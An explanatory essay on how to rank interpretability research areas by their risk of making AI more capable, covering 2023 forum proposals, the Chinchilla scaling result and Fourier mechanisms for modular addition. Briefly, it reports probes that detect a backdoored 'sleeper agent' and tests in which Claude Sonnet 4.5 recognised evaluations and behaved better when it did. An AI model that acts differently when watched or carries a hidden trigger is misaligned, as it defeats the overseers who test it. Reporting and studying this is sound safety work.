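# Criteria for ranking interpretability research areas by their risk of making AI more capable

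## Interpretability research and the four criteria

Interpretability is research into what a neural network computes internally and why it behaves as it does. Much of this work has a safety motive, since a developer who can see how a model reaches its answers is more likely to catch a hidden flaw. The same understanding can also help someone build a more capable system. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, described three ways this could happen: a finding may improve a model directly, it may inspire someone else's improvement, or interpretability tools may speed up ordinary engineering by quickly showing what a change did. Capability-enhancement risk here means how likely a line of research is to make AI systems more capable, and by how much. Writers who try to rank research areas by this risk use four criteria: whether a finding holds across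 models, whether it changes training or only how a finished model is run, who can use it, and whether trial and error would have produced the improvement anyway.

### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network from 2017. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the last layer's output to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One of these tokens becomes the next piece of text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

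Attention heads, the first component of each layer, move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" vector for that token and every earlier one. Multiplying the query with each key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the head copies the value vectors to the current position in those proportions. The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), handles each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, associates MLPs with transforming information and retrieving facts.

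Both components add their output to the vector that came in. If h is the vector entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can work out how much each component contributed, which is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of study.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that define these operations, and they stay the same whatever the input text. Activations are the intermediate results, such as h, that the model computes anew for each input.

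Training sets the model's weights by having it predict the next token across a very large body of text. After each batch, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers then usually adjust the weights further in post-training, using smaller sets of examples or rewards, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Inference means running the finished model with its weights fixed. Both training and inference use compute, the arithmetic operations that the hardware performs. A training run happens once per model, while inference uses compute on every query.

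### The main kinds of interpretability work

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies the activations by learned numbers and adds a constant. If the result predicts the property on new examples, the activations contain information about it. Barez and colleagues stress that this doesn't show whether later layers use the information, but that matters little for detection. They describe a 2024 experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. A probe along a single direction distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

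Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify a network's internal features and algorithms. In circuit analysis, they look for the small set of heads, MLPs and connections that produces one behaviour, such as comparing two numbers. To test a proposed circuit, they might run the model on one input, replace a component's activations with those from a different input, and check whether the output changes as it should if the circuit is correct.

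Single neurons make poor units for this work because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, one attempt at better units, is a second network trained to split a model's activations into many features. Its training penalises both the error in rebuilding the original activations and the total size of the feature values. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input. Researchers then label a feature by inspecting the texts that activate it.

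Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations during inference, without changing its weights. A common method is to average the activations on examples of a wanted behaviour, subtract the average on examples of the unwanted one, and add some multiple of the difference.

Other researchers study how capabilities form during training by comparing copies of a model saved at successive points. Barez and colleagues report that features tracking individual tokens and surface statistics appear early, and more abstract features appear later. A capability can persist while the components that implement it change, so an explanation that holds for one saved copy may fail for the next.

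*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists several possible engineering uses of interpretability research, including skipping computation that does not affect the output, choosing better training data, and training more efficiently by adjusting only the components that a task depends on.

### What counts as a capability gain

A capability gain can be a better score at equal cost, the same score at lower cost, or a new ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the first a "performance effect" and the second an "access effect", and show that one improvement in efficiency produces both. In their example of the access effect, training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Developers with large budgets use the same improvements to reach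 higher performance. New abilities are harder to put on a scale, because an ability such as solving coding problems may appear abruptly even as the error in predicting text falls smoothly.

Researchers compare gains of different kinds by converting them into training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as the compute an old method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same level. A method that saves 5% of training compute therefore has a gain of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The measure also covers improvements made after training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) measures the improved model's performance and estimates how much training compute a model without the improvement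 would have needed to match it.

Gains measured separately do not simply multiply when improvements are combined. Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of well-known improvements and got a total gain of 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x.

### The four criteria

**Generality** is whether a finding holds across many models or only one. A fact about transformers in general is useful to everyone who trains them, whereas a fact about a single network can improve only that network. It is often hard to tell which kind a finding is. Most mechanistic work has focused on three model families, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that studies confined to transformers do not separate model-specific findings from general ones. Barez and colleagues collected stronger evidence that different networks use similar algorithms than that they store information in the same form.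 An idea about how a computation works may therefore carry over to another model even when a particular vector or feature does not.

The **training or inference** criterion separates findings that change how developers build and train models from those that change only how a finished model runs. A better training method can be used in every later model, and its benefits are built into the weights. An inference method leaves the weights unchanged, so someone has to apply it each time. This is a reason to expect larger gains from training, although a large improvement at inference can be worth more than a small one in training. Training here includes post-training, which also changes the weights. Improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the international scientific assessment of that name.

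**Who can act** concerns the people, organisations or AI systems with the skill, compute and access to use a finding. A finding that nobody can apply adds nothing, and some users can gain more from it than others. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding level, so the developers with the most compute gained most from the change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. As another explanation for the historical pattern, the paper suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were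 scaling up at the time.

**Counterfactual gain** is the improvement a finding brings beyond what trial and error would have reached at about the same time. Developers constantly try variants and keep those that score best, without first explaining why they work. Hobbhahn and Chan attribute most past advances to this empirical tuning and to high-level insights. If tuning would have reached the same improvement six months later, the finding contributes only six months' use of it.

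Language model algorithms can improve considerably in six months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, compares three estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance. The estimates imply that this compute halves every six to eight months. If it halves every eight months, developers need about 40% less compute for the same performance after six months. The estimates agree less closely than these figures suggest, because one, from Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running models, while another, from the research group Epoch AI, concerns training.

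### An invented example

The numbers below are made up to show how the criteria combine. Imagine an industry of 20 developers, each of which spends $100 million a month on training and $40 million a month on inference. Finding A saves 5% of training compute. It works on 60% of models, 10 of the developers are able to use it, and tuning would have turned it up six months later. Its value is

0.05 × 0.60 × 10 × $100 million × 6 = $180 million of compute.

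Finding B saves only 2%, but it works on all models and all 20 developers can use it. Developers would have found it by tuning after two months, so it is worth $80 million. A ranks above B. In the table, one fact about A changes at a time and B stays the same.

| Change to finding A | Value of A | Rank against B ($80 million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $180 million | Above |
| Works on 5% of models, not 60% | $15 million | Below |
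| Saves inference compute, not training compute | $72 million | Below |
| 2 developers can use it, not 10 | $36 million | Below |
| Tuning finds it after 1 month, not 6 | $30 million | Below |
| Tuning finds it after 5 years, not 6 months | $1.8 billion | Above |

Two of these results depend heavily on the budgets assumed for the imagined industry. If each developer spent $150 million a month on inference, the inference version of A would be worth $270 million, more than the original. If only two developers could use A, but each spent $400 million a month on training, A would be worth $144 million, still more than B, so the number of users is a poor guide to value unless their budgets are also known.

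Because the inputs multiply, a very low value on one can cancel high values on the rest. The calculation also assumes that A and B do not overlap with other improvements, and it leaves out new abilities, which might matter far more than any saving. A is small compared with the general pace of progress. With a halving time of eight months, a 5% saving is worth about 18 days of ordinary algorithmic improvement.

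### Grading areas and grading findings

The example scores single findings, but the criteria are for grading whole areas of work, such as probing or circuit analysis. An area's grade is an average over findings that differ widely. Suppose 99 findings in an area are worth $1 million each and one is worth $900 million. The average is about $10 million, which is far from the value of any single finding.

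Real research seems to be lopsided in this way. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that a few findings account for most of the impact, and warn that five harmless minor publications are no evidence that a major one will be harmless. The history of algorithms fits their view. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. They estimated that share by extrapolating from small models.

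It may be impossible to identify the exceptional finding in advance. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post expected that people would often not know which insights had mainly helped capabilities until years after publication, once the field had worked out how to use them. A low grade for an area therefore means that most of its findings are unlikely to make AI much more capable, but it does not rule out exceptions.

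## The rankings proposed in 2023

Between April and July 2023, writers on AI safety forums published three attempts to separate riskier interpretability work from safer work. They ran no experiments and argued from a few examples and their own expectations. They sorted work into rough categories rather than ranking every area. Their arguments are still relevant because together they use all four criteria.

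### What the proposals rank

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, by Hobbhahn and Chan, contains the earliest and simplest ranking. Foundational insights rank as the riskiest because they can lead to major changes in architecture or training. Detection methods such as probes carry less risk because they usually don't lead to such changes. Projects that add evidence for an existing finding, for instance by describing another circuit, carry very little risk.

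There was little evidence for this. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. They did know of two papers on new architectures whose authors named Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation. They supported the idea that interpretability tools speed up engineering with only a hypothetical case, in which a developer who can reliably check whether a network has learned a concept adjusts the training, checks again, and succeeds in fewer attempts. The high grade for foundational work therefore rests on two examples and the expectation that people find it easier to improve a system they understand.

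They also saw large differences in risk within a single topic. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. They thought a breakthrough in understanding superposition could lead to architectures that need a tenth of the compute transformers use. But they considered a sparse coding scheme, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, less likely to have this effect than a fundamental insight that let researchers decode overlapping features anywhere in a network.

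Nicholas Kross, another forum writer, started in May 2023 from a definition. Interpretability work is dangerous when it raises the overall capabilities of an AI system without making the system more aligned with human goals. Four rules of thumb follow:

- Work that gives a clearer picture of an AI's thought patterns, without a reliable way to change them, is dangerous.
- Work that makes a system people rely on weaker or less general, but safer, is less dangerous.
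- Work that makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train is dangerous.
- Work that serves as a steering mechanism, or supports one, is less dangerous.

In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, published in July, Shovelain and Mckernon (2023) refer readers to Kross. They also consider it much safer to work out an AI's values than its plans, and consider findings that humans can read much safer than findings that an AI can use on itself. They see little risk in research so specific to one model that it is unlikely to apply elsewhere, such as Neel Nanda's analysis of how a small network performs modular addition.

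| Proposal | Riskier | Safer | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Chan | Foundational insights | Probes, then further circuits | Generality; training or inference |
| Kross | A clearer picture without control | Work tied to steering | None (weighs safety benefit) |
| Kross | Cheaper training of powerful models | Making a model weaker but safer | Training or inference |
| Shovelain and Mckernon | An AI's plans | An AI's values | Training or inference, in part |
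| Shovelain and Mckernon | Findings usable by AI | Findings readable by humans | Who can act |
| Shovelain and Mckernon | Widely applicable findings | Details of one model | Generality |

Counterfactual gain has no row in the table, but Shovelain and Mckernon rely on it when discussing symbol grounding, or how a system's internal symbols come to stand for things in the world. They find this case ambiguous. They suggest that current AI systems may have a rigid set of concepts, which may limit what the systems can do. Research that supplies an insight to remove this limit makes AI much stronger if only a new insight can remove it, but adds little if more compute would remove it anyway.

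### Where the rankings conflict

Kross disagrees most clearly with Hobbhahn and Chan about detection. A probe helps researchers see what a model represents but gives them no way to change it, so it counts as dangerous under Kross's rules, while Hobbhahn and Chan rate its risk as low.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Kross weighs capability against safety, so a finding with a tiny effect on capabilities and none on safety counts as dangerous, while a finding with a large effect on both may not. Capability-enhancement risk ignores safety benefits, so a probe that nobody can use to improve a model should rank near the bottom. Kross also seems to undervalue detection. A developer who knows that a hidden trigger is active can block the answer or withdraw the model, even without being able to change the model's internal workings.

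The rest of the disagreement is about whether understanding a model better helps engineers, and one of Hobbhahn and Chan's own examples fits poorly with their ranking. Their hypothetical developer, who trains a model faster by checking which concepts it has learned, is using a detection method. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) gives a real example, the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activations from a middle layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Charbel-Raphaël complained that the technique's concrete application had been faster inference rather than a system for catching deception. If the prediction is already final at a middle layer, running the remaining layers wastes compute. He added that the paper on faster inference used a very similar method but did not cite the logit lens, so interpretability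 research may not have contributed to the saving.

The rules do not settle how to rank the use of interpretability to assist reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the post-training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. This use is a means of steering, which Kross considers less dangerous, but it may also make capable models easier to train, which Kross considers dangerous. Nanda, one of several researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan sought, described this use and expected it to easily boost both capabilities and alignment. It would rank high on capability-enhancement risk alone, because it changes training and could apply to many models.

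### Values and plans

Shovelain and Mckernon explain their preference for studying values in one sentence: people can feed knowledge of an AI's plans back into the AI to improve its planning. For example, engineers might use a tool that shows which sequence of actions a model is evaluating, find where its plans tend to go wrong, write examples that correct the mistake, and train the model on them. Knowledge of the model's values has no such obvious use, because it does not help the model achieve its goals.

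They give no example, and the distinction between studying a model's values and studying its plans is not clear-cut. Post-training consists largely of shaping what a model prefers, so knowledge of its values can also feed back into training. For example, if a tool showed that a model had come to prefer long answers when its developer wanted correct ones, the developer could fix the reward and get a more useful model. Values and plans are also hard to study separately. Every plan has a goal, so a method good enough to read a model's plans may also reveal much of what it values.

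Research on models' plans has advanced since 2023. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement by the company's mechanistic interpretability team, lists implicit planning among the unexpected things researchers have found inside models. But knowing that a model plans ahead is still far from knowing how to correct its plans. The risk that concerns Shovelain and Mckernon begins only when someone can use what a tool reveals to improve training data or rewards. Whether someone can do this depends more on the tool than on whether it reveals plans or values.

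### The Chinchilla result

Shovelain and Mckernon's main example of understanding that led directly to stronger AI is Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. It came from research on how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a bigger model and more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights, or parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. A developer who doubles the model's size at the same compute therefore has to halve the text.

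OpenAI researchers had concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind's researchers trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and reached a different answer: size and text should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each. They used three methods to reach it. In one of them they fitted this equation to the models' errors in predicting text:

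L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error. E is the part that no model could remove, the middle term is the error due to limited model size, and the last term is the error due to limited training text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind then tested the conclusion by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, its earlier and much larger model. The last three columns below come from putting each model's size and amount of training text into the equation.

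| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Error due to size | Error due to text | Predicted L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little text. Chinchilla lost a little performance by being smaller but gained more from the extra data. It answered about 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60% for Gopher. It also cost much less to run because it had a quarter of the parameters.

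Later work corrected the paper's details but did not overturn its main conclusion. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the paper's graphs and found that the published equation fitted the data badly. Their fit agreed with the paper's other two methods, which recommend around 20 tokens per parameter. With their values, the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla shrinks by about half. Other researchers traced the disagreement with OpenAI's 2020 rule largely to how OpenAI had counted compute and to training settings it had not adjusted for each model size. Developers have moved away from the recommended ratio because it minimises the cost of training without accounting for the cost of using the model. Meta, for example, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

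Whether any of this was interpretability depends on the definition. Google DeepMind defines "mechanistic" as working on a model's internals (its weights and activations) and "interpretability" as understanding or explaining a model's behaviour. The Chinchilla researchers compared prediction errors without looking inside the models, so their work was not mechanistic. They learned how error depends on size and data but not why a model gives a particular answer, so the work fits best in the category Google DeepMind calls standard machine learning. It also falls outside the definition that Sharkey and colleagues use, which concerns the computational mechanisms inside a network.

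In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defines interpretability much more broadly, including informal analysis of how networks learn and behave. Chinchilla would qualify under this definition, along with nearly everything else, since Potts holds that all major innovations derive from such analysis. A ranking based on it would mostly cover ordinary machine learning research.

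Chinchilla scores high on two of the four criteria, generality and training. Gundlach and colleagues count the better division of compute as one of the two changes behind most of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct. But DeepMind found it by training hundreds of models and comparing the results, which is close to empirical tuning. The case shows that a general fact about training can be very useful, but it gives little evidence that people find such facts by studying a network's internals.

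### Whether safety value and capability value rise together

Lucius Bushnaq, who also gave Hobbhahn and Chan his opinion, thinks interpretability has done little for capabilities because it is still very bad at explaining networks. He argues that to align an advanced model, researchers would probably need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without numerical optimisation, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. He thinks anyone who understood models that well could probably build something much better, because people found current architectures mostly by guesswork and there is little sign that they are near the limit of what the hardware and data allow.

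Hobbhahn and Chan think the research's value for safety is likely proportional to its value for capabilities. A commenter on their post compared the research to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors. The commenter accepted that some insights might help safety a bit more than capabilities, but doubted that anyone could identify them in advance.

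Research areas could still be ranked by risk if findings were as useful for capabilities as they are for safety. A finding ten times as useful as another for both purposes would carry ten times the capability-enhancement risk, and a ranking could record that. But the low-risk areas would be the ones that help safety least, so someone choosing a project could not reduce the risk without giving up some of the safety benefit. The claim that nobody can tell in advance how risky a finding will be is a more serious objection because, if true, the grades would be guesses.

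Some evidence counts against strict proportionality. Google DeepMind reports that in Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They learned something important about the model's safety while understanding only a small part of what was happening inside it, far less than Bushnaq thinks alignment requires. The same vector seems unlikely to make the model more capable, and someone could have predicted that beforehand. Bushnaq could reply that improving a test does not align the model.

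In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël warned that insights into how networks represent information could lead to major advances in capabilities. He expected developers to find it easier to use these insights for efficiency than for oversight, because they have clear measures of capability but no clear measure of safety. In a review of his own post around the start of 2025, he called his warning that useful interpretability would be too hazardous to publish basically wrong. He now thought that sparse autoencoders, if they became useful, would probably not boost capabilities much, and that interpretability seemed better at deleting abilities than at adding them. He still would not be greatly surprised if interpretability led to a new kind of AI that learned from much less data.

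The record of sparse autoencoders is equally consistent with Hobbhahn and Chan's guess that a sparse coding scheme would do less for capabilities than a deeper insight and with Bushnaq's view. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then gave them lower priority because they were not useful enough to justify the effort. Since they disappointed as a safety tool, their record doesn't show whether a successful method would have made AI more capable.

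Potts sees the opposite imbalance, with interpretability helping capabilities more than safety. He lists cases in which it improved models, starting with a 2013 study in which Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining image classifiers to find one with the best results of its time. In August 2025, he wrote that he still had no success story in safety. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a post about architectures that drew on induction heads, likewise thought that far more papers applied interpretability methods to capabilities than to alignment. Potts's broad definition accounts for some of the difference, and he was writing shortly before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. But if he is right about the earlier record, interpretability's value for safety had not kept up with its value for capabilities.

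How well anyone can predict a finding's uses probably depends on the kind of finding. Researchers can apply a finished method to a model and measure both general performance and safety, but they cannot test an idea this way before it has applications. Commenting on Charbel-Raphaël's post, Richard Ngo made this point about the benefits of interpretability, arguing that nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity before knowing what it was. The same reasoning applies to harms, and most strongly to foundational insights. These are Hobbhahn and Chan's top category, so a grade for a single finding is least informative there.

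### Whether interpretability is the right category

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, told Hobbhahn and Chan that the worry is not specific to interpretability, because any basic research on machine learning can produce an insight that makes AI stronger. Shovelain and Mckernon's main example, Chinchilla, supports his point, since it falls outside interpretability on most definitions. Casper also expected different types of interpretability research to have very different implications, which is a reason to rank smaller areas instead of giving the whole field one grade.

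He also pointed out that techniques that make a network more interpretable often make it worse at its task, which would lower the grade of some areas. His examples include disentanglement, which tries to give each concept a separate place in the network, and bottlenecks, which force information through a narrow layer that people can inspect. He allowed for exceptions, including model editing tools and some architectures. SoLU, a component that Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret, reduced performance very little.

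Casper's observation applies to networks redesigned to be readable. Most of the work that worries the 2023 writers leaves the network as it is and studies it after training, so the performance of that network doesn't show what other developers might do with the results. For redesigned networks, the observation has held up. Google DeepMind reported some progress on inherently interpretable models in 2025, but no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for the most advanced systems. Developers have little reason to adopt networks that cost more and perform worse.

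That could change if a design were both more interpretable and more efficient. Hobbhahn and Chan considered a breakthrough on superposition that leads to such transformers. They thought a world with these models might be safer than one in which developers relied on scale and trial and error. However, they expected developers to quickly modify the design by trial and error, keeping the efficiency but losing much of the interpretability.

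Casper also suspected that much mechanistic work was of little use to engineers for any purpose. In 2023 he pointed to RLHF as the alignment research that was changing the world. An area that ranks high within interpretability may therefore still pose little risk compared with other safety research.

### Effects too indirect to track

Nanda proposed a narrower test, based on whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher in a way that does not also improve our understanding of models. He thought it was too hard and too paralysing to track effects that pass through other people, such as someone building on a fundamental insight or joining the field because of it.

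Leaving out indirect effects would change the ranking. Hobbhahn and Chan put foundational insights first because of what others might build on them, so these would fall, and methods that someone could apply immediately, such as interpretability-assisted RLHF, would rise. Nanda guessed that most work on fundamental questions was harmless, and he thought that understanding superposition was worth the side effects. But direct and indirect effects are hard to separate. Nanda gave induction heads as an example of a direct effect, while Hobbhahn and Chan used them to illustrate inspiration, in which other people do the capability work.

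That case also shows that people can sometimes trace indirect effects. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* traces the influence of induction heads on the architectures H3 and Hyena, partly through acknowledgements in their papers. It concludes that the two papers would probably not bring advanced AI much closer. Because acknowledgements appear only after the work is done, this kind of tracing can help grade an area by its record but cannot grade a new finding.

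Other indirect effects are even harder to trace. Two commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued, without citing a survey, about whether articles by Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, make people better engineers. One said that university courses use the articles so often that people must think they do. The other replied that courses choose them because they are interesting and well presented, and offered an even bet that none would make a top ten of useful reading chosen by good engineers. The first was willing to bet only at two to one in his own favour.

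The direction of these effects is also uncertain. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne described colleagues who publish many papers on improving AI systems. If he persuaded them to switch to interpretability, they would drift towards work useful for both safety and capabilities, which would make the field look riskier. He thought this would still be progress because they would stop writing their current kind of paper.

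## Modular addition, a mechanism found in one small network

Shovelain and Mckernon cited an analysis of a tiny transformer that adds numbers as an example of interpretability work too narrow to carry much risk. Researchers have since found related mechanisms in large language models and used them to design new ways of encoding numbers. The case tests how well people can judge a finding's generality from the network where it first appeared.

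### Memorising first, generalising later

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 70 + 60 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons on this task. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and kept the rest for testing.

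The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the test pairs, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. One explanation from 2022 was that training moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that also works on other data. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know whether the network changed internally as suddenly as its accuracy did, so they first had to work out how it was adding.

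### How the network adds

The network turns each number into an angle. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes. It then combines the values for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The result is the angle for a + b. Because angles repeat after a full turn, the wrapping at 113 happens automatically. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

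cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score is highest when c is the correct answer.

The arithmetic is easier to follow on an ordinary clock, with a modulus of 12 and k = 1, so that each hour is 30°. To add 9 and 8:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Angle for 9 | 9 × 30° = 270° | cos = 0, sin = −1 |
| Angle for 8 | 8 × 30° = 240° | cos = −0.5, sin = −0.866 |
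| Cosine of the sum | 0 × (−0.5) − (−1) × (−0.866) | −0.866 |
| Sine of the sum | (−1) × (−0.5) + 0 × (−0.866) | 0.5 |
| Score for c = 5 (150°) | (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 |
| Score for c = 6 (180°) | (−0.866) × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 | 0.866 |

The answer is 5, as it should be, since 17 − 12 = 5. The opposite hour, 11, gets the lowest score, −1.

With 113 positions on the circle and k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which would leave little margin for error. The trained network widened the gap by using five values of k at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five scores count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and its neighbours about −2.

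Nanda and colleagues found these values with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Waves at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing all other frequencies from the output cut the error measure by 70%. Removing the directions in the MLP's activations that fed these five frequencies made the network do worse than random guessing.

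Knowing the mechanism let the researchers track it through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training answers and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, while its test results hardly changed. Test performance improved only in the last phase, when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. The general solution had therefore formed gradually, well before the jump in accuracy, which is evidence against the random-wandering explanation.

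### Why it ranked among the safest results

In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Shovelain and Mckernon called such work "so niche", but added that better general techniques and understanding can have unforeseen applications. Hobbhahn and Chan report in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that Nanda would be "pretty surprised" if his grokking work were directly useful for capabilities. The grokking paper supports this view, since its analysis took a great deal of manual effort and its measures for tracking training apply only to small networks on one task.

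The work might still matter by showing developers how to make models generalise sooner. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes an attempt to do this on the same task, with the same modulus and share of training data. The method restricts a small network so that it has less freedom to memorise, for example by limiting the geometry of its internal vectors or by building in the fact that a + b equals b + a. But this requires knowing the solution beforehand, and nobody knows the solution for most of what a language model learns.

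The work might also inspire other designs. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes the acknowledgements of the paper on Hyena, an alternative to attention. The acknowledgements credit "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers" and cite Nanda and colleagues, the 2022 paper that first reported grokking, and Anthropic's work on induction heads. They do not identify anything in Hyena's design that came from modular addition, so they are weak evidence of a contribution.

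### Similar features in large language models

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) tested more directly whether larger models add in the same way. It examined number embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to number tokens before its first layer. In GPT-2-XL and other models, a few frequencies accounted for most of the structure in these vectors. Models trained on addition from scratch were less accurate than pre-trained ones, but giving them the pre-trained number embeddings fixed this.

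In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for Nanda and colleagues' algorithm in three models with six to eight billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They modelled the activations for each number as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so the circle records the last digit. To check that GPT-J used this structure, they gave it a different addition problem, replaced the activations for the first number with the helix for the first number in the original problem, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The score rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34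 with the real activations, and 3.09 with a polynomial curve that had the same number of terms as the helix.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the final token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. For some other tasks (integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation), the helix captured less of what the model used than a general-purpose compression of the activations did. According to a rival account from 2024, language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, each stored in particular neurons, rather than with a single algorithm.

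Ordinary column addition involves modular addition. For example, the last digit of 7 + 8 is 5, which is the sum modulo 10. A model that stores numbers in three-digit tokens has to add modulo 1,000 to produce each token of a long sum. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that this requirement forces small models trained on such sums to develop circular representations.

In the same study, Fu and colleagues found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pre-trained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. These included language models that are not transformers, as well as older word embeddings. But they also showed that a model can have these patterns without representing numbers in a usable way. They trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same text, then trained probes to read whether a number was even or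 odd and what its last digit was. In the table, a score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| System | Pattern with period 10 | Even or odd | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent design) | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes, stronger than the transformer's | About 0 | About 0 |
| Counts of each number in the text, with no model | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |

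The pattern shows only that the average vector for numbers ending in 3, say, differs from the average for numbers ending in 4. If the individual vectors scatter widely around these averages, the groups overlap and a probe cannot separate them. Fu and colleagues proved that separation requires the pattern, but that the pattern can be arbitrarily strong without separation. They criticise earlier work, including that of Nanda and colleagues, for inferring too much from such patterns. The criticism seems less damaging to Nanda and colleagues' work, because they also removed frequencies and checked the effect on the network's answers.

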